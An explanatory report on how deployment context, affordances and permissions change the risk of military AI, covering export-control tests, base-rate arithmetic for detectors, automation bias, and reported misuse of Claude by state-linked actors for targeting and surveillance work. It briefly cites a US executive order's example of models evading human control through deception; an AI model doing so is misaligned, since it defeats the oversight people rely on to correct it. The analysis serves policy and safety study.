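# Dual-use military AI: how deployment context changes risk

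## What do "dual-use", "defensive" and "deployment context" mean for military AI?

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that once required human sight or judgement, such as reading satellite images, routing supply convoys, steering drones or drawing up lists of targets. Much of it is dual-use, meaning it can serve both civilian and military purposes, though legal definitions of the term vary. How dangerous a system is may depend far more on where a military connects it, what it is allowed to do there and how fast people have to act on its output than on its intended purpose, which is how people usually describe it.

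An image-recognition model is a program that learns from labelled pictures to name the objects in new ones. An army's historical office could use one to sort old photographs under "bridge", "lorry" or "aircraft". An air base could connect the same model to its perimeter cameras and sound a siren whenever the model labels something in the sky a drone. An intelligence unit could run it on live video from a surveillance aircraft and add any vehicle the model labels "rocket launcher" to a list of possible targets.

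Even if the model errs equally often in all three places, its errors have different consequences. In the archive, a wrong label wastes a few minutes of a historian's time. At the base, a drone that the model misses may kill people, while guards learn to ignore the siren after a run of false alarms. In the intelligence unit, a wrong label on a farm lorry can lead to a strike on its driver.

The word "dual-use" captures almost none of this difference, because it separates civilian from military uses and all three of these uses are within one armed force. The line between civilian and military also varies by country. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues observe that some states give their armed forces policing, border control and disaster relief, while others limit them to combat.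 They add that armies often adapt civilian logistics software for transport and stock-keeping.

### From sensor to weapon

A command chain is the series of people and systems that pass information up and orders down a military organisation. In simplified form, the chain for an air or artillery strike starts with a sensor, such as a camera, radar or radio receiver. An analyst interprets the data and sends a report to a commander, who weighs it against the mission, the law and the rules of engagement (standing orders on when troops may use force) and decides whether to strike. The order then goes to a crew or directly to a weapon, and the weapon strikes the target.

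AI can be used at every link in the chain from sensor to commander to weapon. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe programs that search imagery and communications traffic from sensors for patterns a human analyst might miss. They also describe tools for commanders that compare courses of action, or that combine blast radius, population density and timing into advice on whether a strike would be lawful. Software in the weapon can keep a drone on its route after the radio link fails. AI is also used outside the chain, in supply, maintenance and training.

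Where AI enters the chain from sensor to commander matters because each person sees only what the earlier steps pass on. An error near the sensor reaches the commander as one more line in a report, and the line may not show that a program wrote it.

Some programs now span several links at once. Ukraine's battlefield software Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in Donbas, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Delta's builders later added friend-or-foe identification, live video with AI analysis and secure messaging. Delta is an informal case of scope growth, the gradual addition of tasks, users, connections or permissions beyond those first approved.

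### Decision aids, weapons and the human "loop"

A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions to a person who formally decides. A weapon system applies force. Much regulation depends on this distinction. The main American policy on autonomy in weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not cover the archive sorter or the base's siren. Officials draw a similar line for counter-drone equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo, signed by US defence secretary Pete Hegseth in September 2026, under which passive sensors and other systems that are not weapons will not undergo extensive legal review. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*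 (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth later issued a corrected version of counter-drone guidance, apparently this memo, so the details may have changed.

The target list is harder to classify. The Department of Defense counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it identifies possible targets, points them out to an operator and ranks the ones selected, as long as the operator decides which to engage. A separate analysis program that performs the same functions with no weapon attached does not obviously count as a weapon system, even though the computation and its likely result can be identical.

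Bondar and Mande think this leaves out the layer where the lethal choice happens. They would extend the directive to any software that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or commands one. That wording would still miss a program that only recommends targets, since a person has to act before anything fires. Elsewhere in the paper, they would include any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This wider version covers the target list. It might also cover the base's siren, if gunners fire on its warning, and perhaps the software that routes their ammunition. The narrow version is easier to administer but leaves most of the gap open.

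The definitions given here come from the directive's January 2023 text and may change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, the president ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, a deadline that fell in early September. The definitions are also American, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

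Discussions of human control use a second set of terms. A human is "in the loop" if a person must approve each action, and "on the loop" if the system acts unless a person stops it. The Congressional Research Service matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to those that operators supervise and can halt. A weapon that selects and engages targets with no further human intervention is "out of the loop". The categories depend on the operator's role in choosing targets and have little to do with technical sophistication. A "fire and forget" missile counts as in the loop even though nobody steers it after launch, because a person picked its target.

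The Department of Defense allows the person choosing targets to select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a target group, but not a general class, such as a model of tank. The Just Security essay *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case in which this rule is hard to apply. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the original approval allows the drones to hunt the tanks one by one.

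One machine can also move between the categories. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security that the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort, which puts the operator in the loop. If the manufacturer's account is right, the Altius's category depends on procedure as well as engineering.

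Formal approval is a useful safeguard only if the operator checks what they are approving. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. An operator with this bias may approve everything while still formally being in the loop. Persi Paoli and colleagues also describe the opposite failure, algorithm aversion, in which people distrust the system and ignore it. Poor interfaces and inadequate training make both worse.

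### Three meanings of "defensive"

Calling a military system defensive may mean that engineers designed it to protect something, that a unit is currently using it to stop an incoming attack, or that the state that owns it is resisting aggression rather than committing it.

A hypothetical case shows how the designer's aim, the system's task and the state's posture can differ. A company develops a radar and tracking program to protect bases from drones. A state buys it, invades its neighbour and installs it around a captured airfield. The designer's aim and the task are both defensive, but the state is the aggressor. A month later, the occupying gunners start using the recorded tracks to work out where the drones take off, and they shell the launch crews. The product is the same, but its task is now offensive, though the gunners might well call this defence too. If the invaded country had bought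 the system and done the same shelling, the task would still be offensive, but the state's posture would be defensive.

Real operations can also be defensive in one sense and offensive in another. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopter drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. The task was offensive, but Ukraine was defending itself against an invasion.

The Pentagon directive uses the tactical sense. It exempts certain weapons from an extra round of senior approval if operators supervise them and they engage equipment rather than people in "local defense", which means stopping sudden or massed attacks on crewed installations and platforms. Another clause extends the exemption to weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles on operations. That clause sets no conditions on what the vehicle itself is doing, so a weapon that protects an uncrewed boat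 on its way to attack a harbour would seem to qualify.

### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

If a system's stated purpose is too coarse a description, a more detailed one has to replace it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offer three terms. They devised them for loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, but the terms apply equally well to less serious failures such as a wrong label.

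An AI system's deployment context is its intended use case together with the specific environment where it operates. A context is high-stakes when a malfunction there would probably do severe damage and when complexity and lack of time let one failure set off others. Malfunctions need not be more frequent in such contexts. Within one military, a system that only scans and transliterates archival documents has a different risk profile from one in active use for targeting, and only the targeting system counts as high-stakes.

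The word "intended" in their definition is ambiguous, because a developer and a military unit can intend different uses for the same system. The definition is useful only if it refers to the task the unit actually gives the system.

Affordances are the resources and connections through which a system can affect the world, such as a data feed, an email account or a link to a launcher. Permissions are what the system is authorised to do with its affordances, with or without human approval. Stix and colleagues give the example of a system that can access and read a social media site but lacks permission to post. A system may also have permission to post but no connection to the site. In a gun battery, the cable from the computer to the launcher is an affordance, and the authority to send a firing command through it is a permission. Software may enforce that permission, or the permission may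 exist only as a standing order, which an officer can change quickly.

The three uses of the image-recognition model now come apart clearly.

| | Army archive | Base warning | Target nomination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | Labelling old photographs in an office | Watching the sky around an air base | Picking out vehicles in live video during a conflict |
| Affordances | A folder of scanned images | Camera feeds and a siren | Video feeds and a connection to the target list |
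| Permissions | File pictures without asking | Sound the alarm without asking | Add candidates to the list; a person approves each strike |
| Time to catch an error | Years | Seconds | Minutes or days |
| Result of a wrong label | A misfiled picture | A missed attack, or guards who stop listening | A strike on the wrong people |

If the siren is replaced with a link to an interceptor gun that fires unless a guard objects, the environment and the stated purpose of protecting the base stay the same. But a wrong label on a returning friendly drone can now lead to fratricide, an attack by a force on its own or allied personnel or equipment.

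Stix and colleagues expect limits on affordances and permissions to make harm less likely and less severe, other things being equal, and they attach review steps to each term. They argue for this effect but do not measure it. They also concede that a system with fewer connections and less authority is less useful.

### How much does the stated purpose predict?

A system's stated purpose is the task a developer, buyer or government says it is for. How much of the system's risk does that statement predict?

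A military AI system's intended purpose surely matters, because it guides which data the engineers collect, which failures they test for and what the operator sees on the screen. The Pentagon directive's exemption for local defence also depends on how a weapon's sponsors intend to use it. But the directive forbids commanders to employ or modify weapons outside the exempt uses without specific approval, a rule that would be pointless if actual use always matched intended use. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, warns that one office will pick up a model that another office built and reviewed for a different mission. This is a prediction about a US domestic security department, but the same thing could easily happen in an army.

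A system's intrinsic properties also matter. Stix and colleagues classify capabilities (what a system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do) as intrinsic, but set them aside because researchers do not yet agree on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, or at what level. For the image model, the relevant properties are more familiar. It should be accurate, because an inaccurate model connected to a gun is dangerous whatever anyone's intentions. It should also be robust, so that fog, camouflage or deliberate deception does not easily cause errors.

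Yet a system's accuracy depends partly on the setting. Persi Paoli and colleagues warn that a system that meets its standard in the desert may perform worse in snow, and that a system trained without data from places where people ordinarily carry arms may wrongly classify the custom as a threat. How likely an alarm is to be correct also depends on the base rate, the share of real threats among all the objects a system examines. Where nearly everything in the sky is a bird, even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms.

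A fair test of whether a system's stated purpose predicts its risk would compare the same model in different deployment contexts. If purpose predicts risk well, systems built to protect should rarely kill people on their own side, and tools bought for analysis should rarely end up influencing strikes.

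## How do laws decide which AI counts as dual-use?

A law usually has to classify AI systems before anyone knows what a particular buyer will do with them. Legislators have tried classifying them by their technical characteristics, by the purpose their maker declares, by who will use them and for what, and by the most dangerous things they can do. Most rules combine at least two of these criteria.

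The EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) governs exports from the Union. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616* reproduces its main articles. The regulation covers items, including software, that "can be used for both civil and military purposes". That definition is too broad to determine which items need an export licence, since it includes even a word processor, which armies use to write letters. The regulation therefore requires licences for items on a list called Annex I, and its "catch-all" clauses can require them for items that are not on the list.

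### Technical characteristics

The best-known lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that keeps one list for arms and another for dual-use goods and technologies. The Arrangement is not a treaty, so each state has to write the lists into its own law. Any change to the lists needs the consent of every member, including Russia. The EU's Annex I follows internationally agreed lists like these. According to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the annex's categories include computers, electronics, navigation, and sensors and lasers. The American equivalent is *Part 742*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department. It builds on a national control list and has separate rules for high-performance computers and devices that intercept communications.

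Entries on these lists describe properties that engineers can measure. Since 2023, the American entry for advanced chips has used a score called "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The entry covers chips that score 4,800 or more. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992 and the entry covers it. The H20, a later chip that Nvidia designed for Chinese buyers, performs about 148 trillion and scores roughly 2,370. That is just under a lower threshold of 2,400, which applies to chips with enough computing power per square millimetre.

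In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China anyway. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to export some faster chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Thresholds and licensing policy can both change within months, so these figures illustrate how the rules work but may not show exactly what they cover in late 2026.

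BIS also tried to list models. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, unless the developer had published them. In May 2025, days before most exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. That left the control list with entries for chips but none for the models trained on them.

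A technical test covers a powerful chip whatever use the buyer states, but it can easily miss a program that needs little computing power and is used in a dangerous setting. For example, an image-recognition model that picks out rocket launchers in live video might run on hardware far below any of these thresholds.

### Declared purpose

Under the EU AI Act, many of the duties on a civilian system depend on its "intended purpose", which the Act defines by what the provider says in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The Act excludes systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and the Act's preamble treats public international law as the better framework for military AI. In practice, this leaves military systems to international law and each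 state's own weapons reviews.

Under the Act's preamble, a system sold for civilian purposes falls outside the Act when someone uses it for military ones, with or without modification. Suppose a company sells a photo sorter to museums, and an army then uses it on drone video. The Act still covers the museums' copies but not the army's, although the code is identical. If the company markets the product to both museums and armies, the product has to comply with the Act, but the army's use of it is still exempt.

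A military system comes under the Act when it is put to civilian use. If an army lends its drone-tracking software to the police for a demonstration, even for a weekend, whoever uses it there must make sure it complies. The Act therefore goes by a system's declared purpose until the system crosses between military and civilian use, and then by its actual use. Under export law, however, the software would probably remain a military item even if a relief agency bought it, because entries on arms lists usually describe items designed or modified for military use.

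The EU's export rules have their own purpose test for surveillance tools, which counts only items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons". *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by the American AI developer Anthropic, describes a subscriber who used the company's Claude language models to do most of the engineering for a phone-surveillance platform. The subscriber was probably a consultant in Bamako, and the platform monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform would seem to fit the EU definition, but Claude falls outside it because it was not designed for covert surveillance.

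A declared purpose can also be false, and the people doing the work may not know it. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

### End use and end user

Article 4 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation requires a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities tell the exporter that it may be intended for certain uses, including a "military end-use" in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who already knows of such a use has to report it and wait for a decision.

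The catch-all clause defines military end-use narrowly. It covers building an item into listed military equipment, using production, test or analytical equipment to develop, make or maintain such equipment, and using unfinished products in a plant that makes it. The drafters seem to have had factories in mind, and the clause does not clearly cover the use that matters most here, which is choosing targets. An embargoed army that runs an image-recognition model on office laptops to choose targets isn't manufacturing anything, and it is unclear whether the model has become part of a weapon. A licensing office could argue that a laptop connected to a target list belongs to a fire-control system, which is military equipment. Member states may also restrict unlisted exports for reasons of public security or human rights.

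American rules define the user much more widely. eCFR's *Restrictions on certain exports, reexports and transfers (in-country) of microprocessors*, current to 6 August 2026, requires a licence to send certain chips to a group of countries that includes China and Russia if exporters "know, have reason to know, or are informed by BIS" of a military end use or end user. BIS refuses applications by default. Military end users include the armed services, the national police, intelligence organisations and anyone whose work is intended to support military end uses. An army's historical office in one of these countries would therefore count as a military end user, and an exporter would need a licence to supply these chips for its photo sorter.

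The microprocessor rule also has a technical threshold, but it now excludes very little. The rule's text, which dates from 2014, covers 32-bit chips that perform at least 5 billion calculations a second, and an ordinary phone does far more than that. Whether the rule applies therefore depends almost entirely on what the exporter knows about the customer.

Other American rules apply to named customers. BIS keeps a list of military end users, but CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 744* shows that the licence requirement for them covers only items on a second list. That list, in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*, begins with depleted uranium and certain fibres. A buyer that the government has publicly identified as military may still be free to order items that neither this list nor any other rule covers.

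American law also restricts what people do, even if they ship nothing. As BIS explained when it amended its rules in 2021, the governing statute requires the president to control the activities of US persons in connection with foreign military intelligence services. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including US Persons Activities Controls* proposed extending these controls to defined military end users, military production and intelligence end users. Rules on activities suit AI better than rules on goods because a company can help a foreign army by answering its questions with a model that stays on the company's own computers.

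An end-use test works only if the seller knows the truth about the buyer. Anthropic describes a self-identified procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who tried to buy German magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, through a Chinese distributor. The manager claimed the Russian customer wanted them for civilian biomedical work. Emails that Claude helped draft presented the buyer as an unnamed research organisation, but briefings to the manager's director described the effort as a way around European trade controls. The German manufacturer might have checked its customer carefully and still found only a Chinese distributor.

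Timing is another weakness. The European catch-all applies to the export, so it is hard to enforce against a buyer who changes the use a year later. American law counts a change of end use within a foreign country as a transfer, which may need its own licence. In principle, this covers a hospital that gives its computers to a missile laboratory, but BIS would probably struggle to find out.

Even where it works, the end-use test covers only whether the customer is military and sometimes whether the item goes into a weapon. It leaves out most of the deployment context, including what the system is connected to, who approves its output and how many seconds they have to do so.

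### Dangerous capability

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined "dual-use foundation models" without requiring any link to armed forces. The term covered models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that showed, or could easily be modified to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with these capabilities counted even if its safeguards made it refuse every dangerous request.

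Capability is hard to measure in advance, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until officials wrote a better technical definition, developers had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. The reports covered security measures and safety test results, but developers did not need a licence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU AI Act similarly presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, and it gives the model's provider extra duties.

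Only a capability test covers a powerful general model regardless of who sells or buys it. Like the technical test, though, it misses small specialised systems. A drone's target-recognition program could have a thousandth of the parameters that the American definition required and still be used to kill people. That definition would also have covered a giant model that an army used only for payroll questions.

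### Claude under all four tests

Claude is a commercial model that people use for writing, programming and research. On 10 September 2026, about six months into the war between the United States and Iran, Anthropic reported that an "Iran-nexus" actor had used Claude to develop recommendations for targeting US naval forces. With Claude's help, the actor built a program to compile "targeting handbooks" from public information. The handbooks and related files included a roster of US personnel taken from captions on military photographs, the transponder codes that ships and aircraft broadcast, scripts for querying commercial satellite imagery, and a list of websites that exposed naval movements. The actor also had Claude catalogue known security flaws in shipboard satellite terminals, communications equipment and industrial control products.

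Anthropic banned the account and gave its findings to government authorities. It reports no attack resulting from the work, as Mint's *US-Iran war* points out, and the attribution to Iran rests on Anthropic's own investigation. Ceder (2026) names Iran itself in the headline *Iran used Claude to target US Navy in Middle East, Anthropic says*, while Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, uses the more cautious "Iran-linked operation", which is closer to what Anthropic claims.

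The table compares this account with that of an office worker who uses Claude to tidy up spreadsheets.

| Test | The office worker | The Iran-linked actor |
|---|---|---|
| Technical characteristics | The chips may be on a list; the chatbot probably is not | The same |
| Declared purpose | A general assistant | The same, since the provider's description has not changed |
| End use or end user | No concern | A clear concern, if the seller knows |
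| Dangerous capability | Depends on the model's abilities | The same |

Only the end-use test distinguishes the two customers, and it depends on facts that Anthropic did not have when it opened the account. Ceder writes that Anthropic banned the account after learning how it was being used.

The technical test is hard to apply because nothing on a control list obviously crossed a border. The actor received text and code, while the chips and the weights stayed where they were. Some answers, such as missile guidance software, could themselves be controlled technology, but the handbooks drew on public sources. The EU regulation exempts public-domain information from its controls on technical assistance for listed items. If the actor was in Iran, American sanctions probably barred the service anyway, because they prohibit most services to the country regardless of how a product is classified.

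Claude's declared purpose wouldn't identify it as dual-use either, because Anthropic doesn't sell the model for naval targeting. The AI Act wouldn't govern the handbooks, even if someone had compiled them in the EU, because it excludes purely military uses.

The 2023 order's definition might well have covered Claude, but because of its cyber capabilities. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group that set up automated workflows with Claude to look for security flaws in network equipment. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible "zero-day" findings, meaning flaws unknown to the manufacturer, in a single month. That is close to the order's cyberattack example. Compiling a handbook from photo captions and ship transponders is much more ordinary work, and a model too weak to raise concerns about cyberattacks could probably do much of it.

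The same customer also developed software for Iranian state systems, including parts of a domestic surveillance platform that combined number-plate recognition with the interception of mobile-phone identifiers. Under European rules, a military handbook and a surveillance tool would raise questions under separate clauses, which have different definitions and require authorities to find different evidence, so a single label fits this customer poorly.

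### Lists or uses?

The main argument for lists is that they are easier to enforce. A chip has a part number and a data sheet, so an exporter can find out before signing a contract whether the sale needs a licence, and two customs officers should reach the same answer without guessing the buyer's intentions. Controls can also make evasion harder and more expensive for determined buyers. According to the Moscow manager's briefings, European controls blocked direct supply, and the manager had to plan a route through other countries, which added a markup.

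The argument for use-based rules is that they restrict harmful uses directly. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, which a blanket ban on those institutions would also stop. Anthropic also linked nine accounts to a group in Russia that was building software for an armed drone swarm, and eight of the nine did only ordinary freelance work. A use-based rule could, in principle, stop the drone work without blocking the civilian science or the freelance work.

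This advantage depends on whether someone can see how the AI is used. A customs officer can inspect a crate of chips but learns little about what the chips will run. With a hosted model such as Claude, the developer can examine the requests, though a user can split a project into pieces that look harmless. In the Moscow case, Anthropic says the requests for quotes and supplier details seemed "individually mundane".

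Once the software runs on the user's own machines, even the AI developer can't see it. The Malian platform ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account stopped the design work but not the surveillance. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to build software for attacking air defences had also connected it to a model on an internal network. A weapons cell in northern Yemen had already built a simulation toolkit that worked offline.

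Lists therefore seem better suited to chips, and use-based rules to hosted models, provided that the developer monitors how those models are used. Neither approach works well for models that anyone can download. The EU regulation treats making controlled software available electronically to people outside the Union as an export, but a model is controlled only if it is on the list or falls under a catch-all. After the download, there is no seller to notice if a model used to sort a museum's photos is now being used to find rocket launchers.

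## How can the same system become riskier when only its setting changes?

An armed force can make a program far more dangerous, or far safer, by moving it from one base to another without changing its code. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) treats risk as arising when people use a system for a particular decision, not as an attribute of the system. Risk then depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do, including whether anyone could spot the mistake in time, and on how much weight people give the system's output compared with other evidence. The setting can change that weight. An analyst can treat an image model's label as a hint when radio intercepts and scouts' reports are available, but may have nothing else to go on if both are lost.

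Six kinds of change can make an unchanged model riskier. Real threats may become rarer, the inputs may become unfamiliar, or people may have more output to check in less time. Engineers may connect the model to other systems, commanders may widen its permissions, and an adversary may learn how to exploit it.

### Rare threats

Suppose a detector sounds an alarm for 99% of hostile objects and 0.1% of friendly ones. A unit uses it at a besieged base, where the detector examines 1,000 hostile objects and 100 friendly ones. The unit then moves it to a quiet base, where it examines 10 hostile objects and 40,000 friendly ones. These numbers are illustrative.

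Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real. Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Threats that set off the alarm make up b × d of all the objects, and friendly objects that set it off make up (1 − b) × f. The share of alarms that are real is therefore:

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

At the besieged base, b is 1,000 out of 1,100, or about 91%, and the formula gives 99.99%. At the quiet base, b is 10 out of 40,010, or about 0.025%, and the formula gives 19.8%. Counting the objects gives the same results.

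| | Besieged base | Quiet base |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 1,000 | 10 |
| Friendly objects | 100 | 40,000 |
| Correct alarms | 990 | 9.9 |
| False alarms | 0.1 | 40 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 99.99% | 19.8% |
| Threats missed | 10 | 0.1 |

Almost every alarm at the besieged base is real, while about four in five at the quiet base are false. The quiet base's ratio of friendly objects to threats is realistic. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, counted roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile that American-made Patriot air-defence batteries engaged in Iraq in 2003.

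A better detection rate would hardly help the quiet base. If the detector caught every threat, 20% of alarms would be real instead of 19.8%. To make half of them real, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in 1,000 to about one in 4,000.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) reached the same conclusion about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log entries a day, about 20 of them from break-ins. Even if the software caught all 20 and gave a false alarm for only one harmless entry in 100,000, about a third of its alarms would be false. Axelsson believed that a security officer would quickly learn to ignore alarms that were wrong so often, but he didn't test this in the paper.

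The problem at the besieged base is instead that a silent detector is weaker evidence of safety. The detector raises no alarm for about 110 objects there, and 10 of them are threats. At the quiet base, only about one in 400,000 of the objects that raise no alarm is a threat. A crew that moves from the quiet base to the besieged one will find the alarms much more trustworthy, but it can no longer assume that no alarm means no danger.

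### Unfamiliar inputs

The calculation assumes that the detector has the same error rates in both places, which is unlikely. A model learns from examples, and it usually still gives an answer when an input is unlike any of them. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) contrasts mechanical equipment, which tends to fail in predictable and repeatable ways, with AI, whose failures can depend on context and be hard to anticipate.

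Small changes in the false-alarm rate matter a lot when threats are rare. If unfamiliar birds or a different sort of civilian drone raised the rate at the quiet base from 0.1% to 1%, the detector would produce 400 false alarms instead of 40, and the share of alarms that were real would drop from about 20% to 2.4%. Most people would still call a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate accurate. The rate can also fall in a new setting, since a clear sky containing only aircraft may be easier for the model than its training conditions.

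A test can hide the problem if its data resemble the training data. Axelsson raised this objection to a study that seemed to show low false-alarm rates for intrusion detectors. The developers had already seen training data very similar to the evaluation data, so the study did not really test how often the detectors would raise false alarms on new data.

Surroundings also change how much harm a mistake does. In February 2026, border agents near El Paso, Texas, fired an anti-drone laser on loan from the Pentagon at an object that turned out to be Mylar balloons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the agents hit nothing. Neither outlet attributes the mistake to software, so the incident is weak evidence about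 AI. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which unnamed sources said the agents had not consulted, closed the airspace for a few hours, and airlines cancelled flights in a city of nearly 700,000 people, whereas the same shot on a remote desert range would have caused very little disruption.

### More output than people can check

Human reviewers can catch many of a system's errors, but their time is limited. The number of errors that get past them is the number of outputs, times the error rate, times the share of errors they miss.

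Suppose an image model mislabels 1% of the vehicles it reports. In a quiet month it reports 1,000 vehicles, 10 of them wrongly. Analysts catch 90% of the errors, so one gets through. Then fighting breaks out, and the model reports 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them wrongly. The same analysts now catch only half of the errors, so 50 get through.

The model is as accurate as before, but 50 times as many errors reach the people who use its reports, because it produces ten times as many reports and analysts miss 50% of the errors instead of 10%. If the analysts have 100 hours for the work in either month, they can spend six minutes on each report in the quiet month but only 36 seconds during the fighting. To bring the number of missed errors back to one by improving the model alone, its developers would have to cut the error rate from 1% to 0.02%.

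These catch rates are invented too. Experiments such as the one in *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), which compares automation bias at the US Military Academy with that of the general public, are needed to measure how far real ones fall under pressure. One reason to expect a fall is that a reviewer who approves every report without looking will be right 99% of the time and will seldom see any immediate sign of a mistake. The security officer in Axelsson's office stops checking because too many of the machine's alarms are false, whereas the analyst stops after learning to trust reports that are almost always right.

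Commanders may also allow less time for each decision because the software is fast. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) warns that decision support built on language models can speed up decisions until little time remains for critical deliberation. This is an argument about what might happen, and a headquarters could instead spend the saved time on more thorough checks. Under fire, though, most headquarters would probably be tempted to use it to make more decisions.

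Extra time only helps if reviewers have other evidence to check the model's output against. An analyst who sees the same blurred image as the model may miss its error whether they have six minutes or sixty. If the analyst can ask a scout to look at the vehicle, one radio call may settle whether the model is right.

### Connections to other systems

Connecting systems lets an error in one spread to others, and can hide how uncertain the original output was. Suppose the image model labels a farm lorry a rocket launcher, with 60% confidence. If the link to the target list passes on the label without the percentage, the officer reading the list can't see that the label is uncertain. A planning tool might then send a drone for a closer look, and a supply program might move ammunition towards the guns. Several systems would then appear to confirm the label, although all of them depend on it. Stix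 and colleagues recommend tracing, before deployment, how a failure could spread through connected systems, including those that contain no AI.

Adding connections does not always increase risk. Suppose the quiet base adds a second detector with the same error rates and acts only when both sound an alarm. If the two detectors err independently, the expected number of friendly objects that set off both is 40,000 × 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.04. About 9.8 of the 10 threats would set off both, so more than 99% of the double alarms would be real, compared with 20% of alarms from one detector.

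But if the second detector uses the same camera and was trained on the same pictures, it may make all the same mistakes. In the worst case, the 40 false alarms remain, and the crew now has what looks like independent confirmation of each one. Whether the second detector makes the base safer depends on how often both are wrong about the same object, which can't be calculated from their separate accuracy rates.

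A missing connection can be just as harmful. About two weeks after the El Paso incident, soldiers used a laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles away. The drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection, which had launched it without notifying the military's border task force, DefenseScoop reported. In a joint statement, the agencies involved called the drone "seemingly threatening". It may well have looked that way to soldiers who didn't know their own government was flying one there. A phone call would probably have prevented the shootdown, which a more powerful sensor might not have done.

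### Wider permissions

A detector's permissions determine what happens after a false alarm. At the quiet base, a detector allowed to sound a siren makes the guards look up 40 times for nothing. If the base allows it to fire an interceptor gun, it shoots at 40 friendly objects.

Acting on an alarm does less expected harm than doing nothing when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × H, where p is the probability that the alarm is real, M is the harm from a threat that nobody stops, and H is the harm from acting against a friendly object. At the quiet base, p is about 0.2, so M has to be more than four times H. If the alarm sounds a siren, H is a few minutes of the guards' attention, and almost any attack would be more than four times as bad. If it fires a gun, H may be the loss of an aircraft and its crew, and few threats to the base would be four times as bad.

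At the besieged base, the odds that an alarm is real are 9,900 to one. Firing automatically can be reasonable there even if losing a friendly aircraft would be far worse than a hit on the base. The rule is crude because it assumes that the gun always works and that nobody has time to check. Where a guard has time, asking first is usually better than either firing or doing nothing. Still, the rule shows why permission to fire automatically can be reckless at one base even if it suited another.

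Stix and colleagues apply the computer-security principle of least privilege, which gives a system only the permissions its task requires. They also recommend reassessing those permissions at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. Under this approach, the unit that moved its detector from the besieged base to the quiet one would have to justify automatic fire again.

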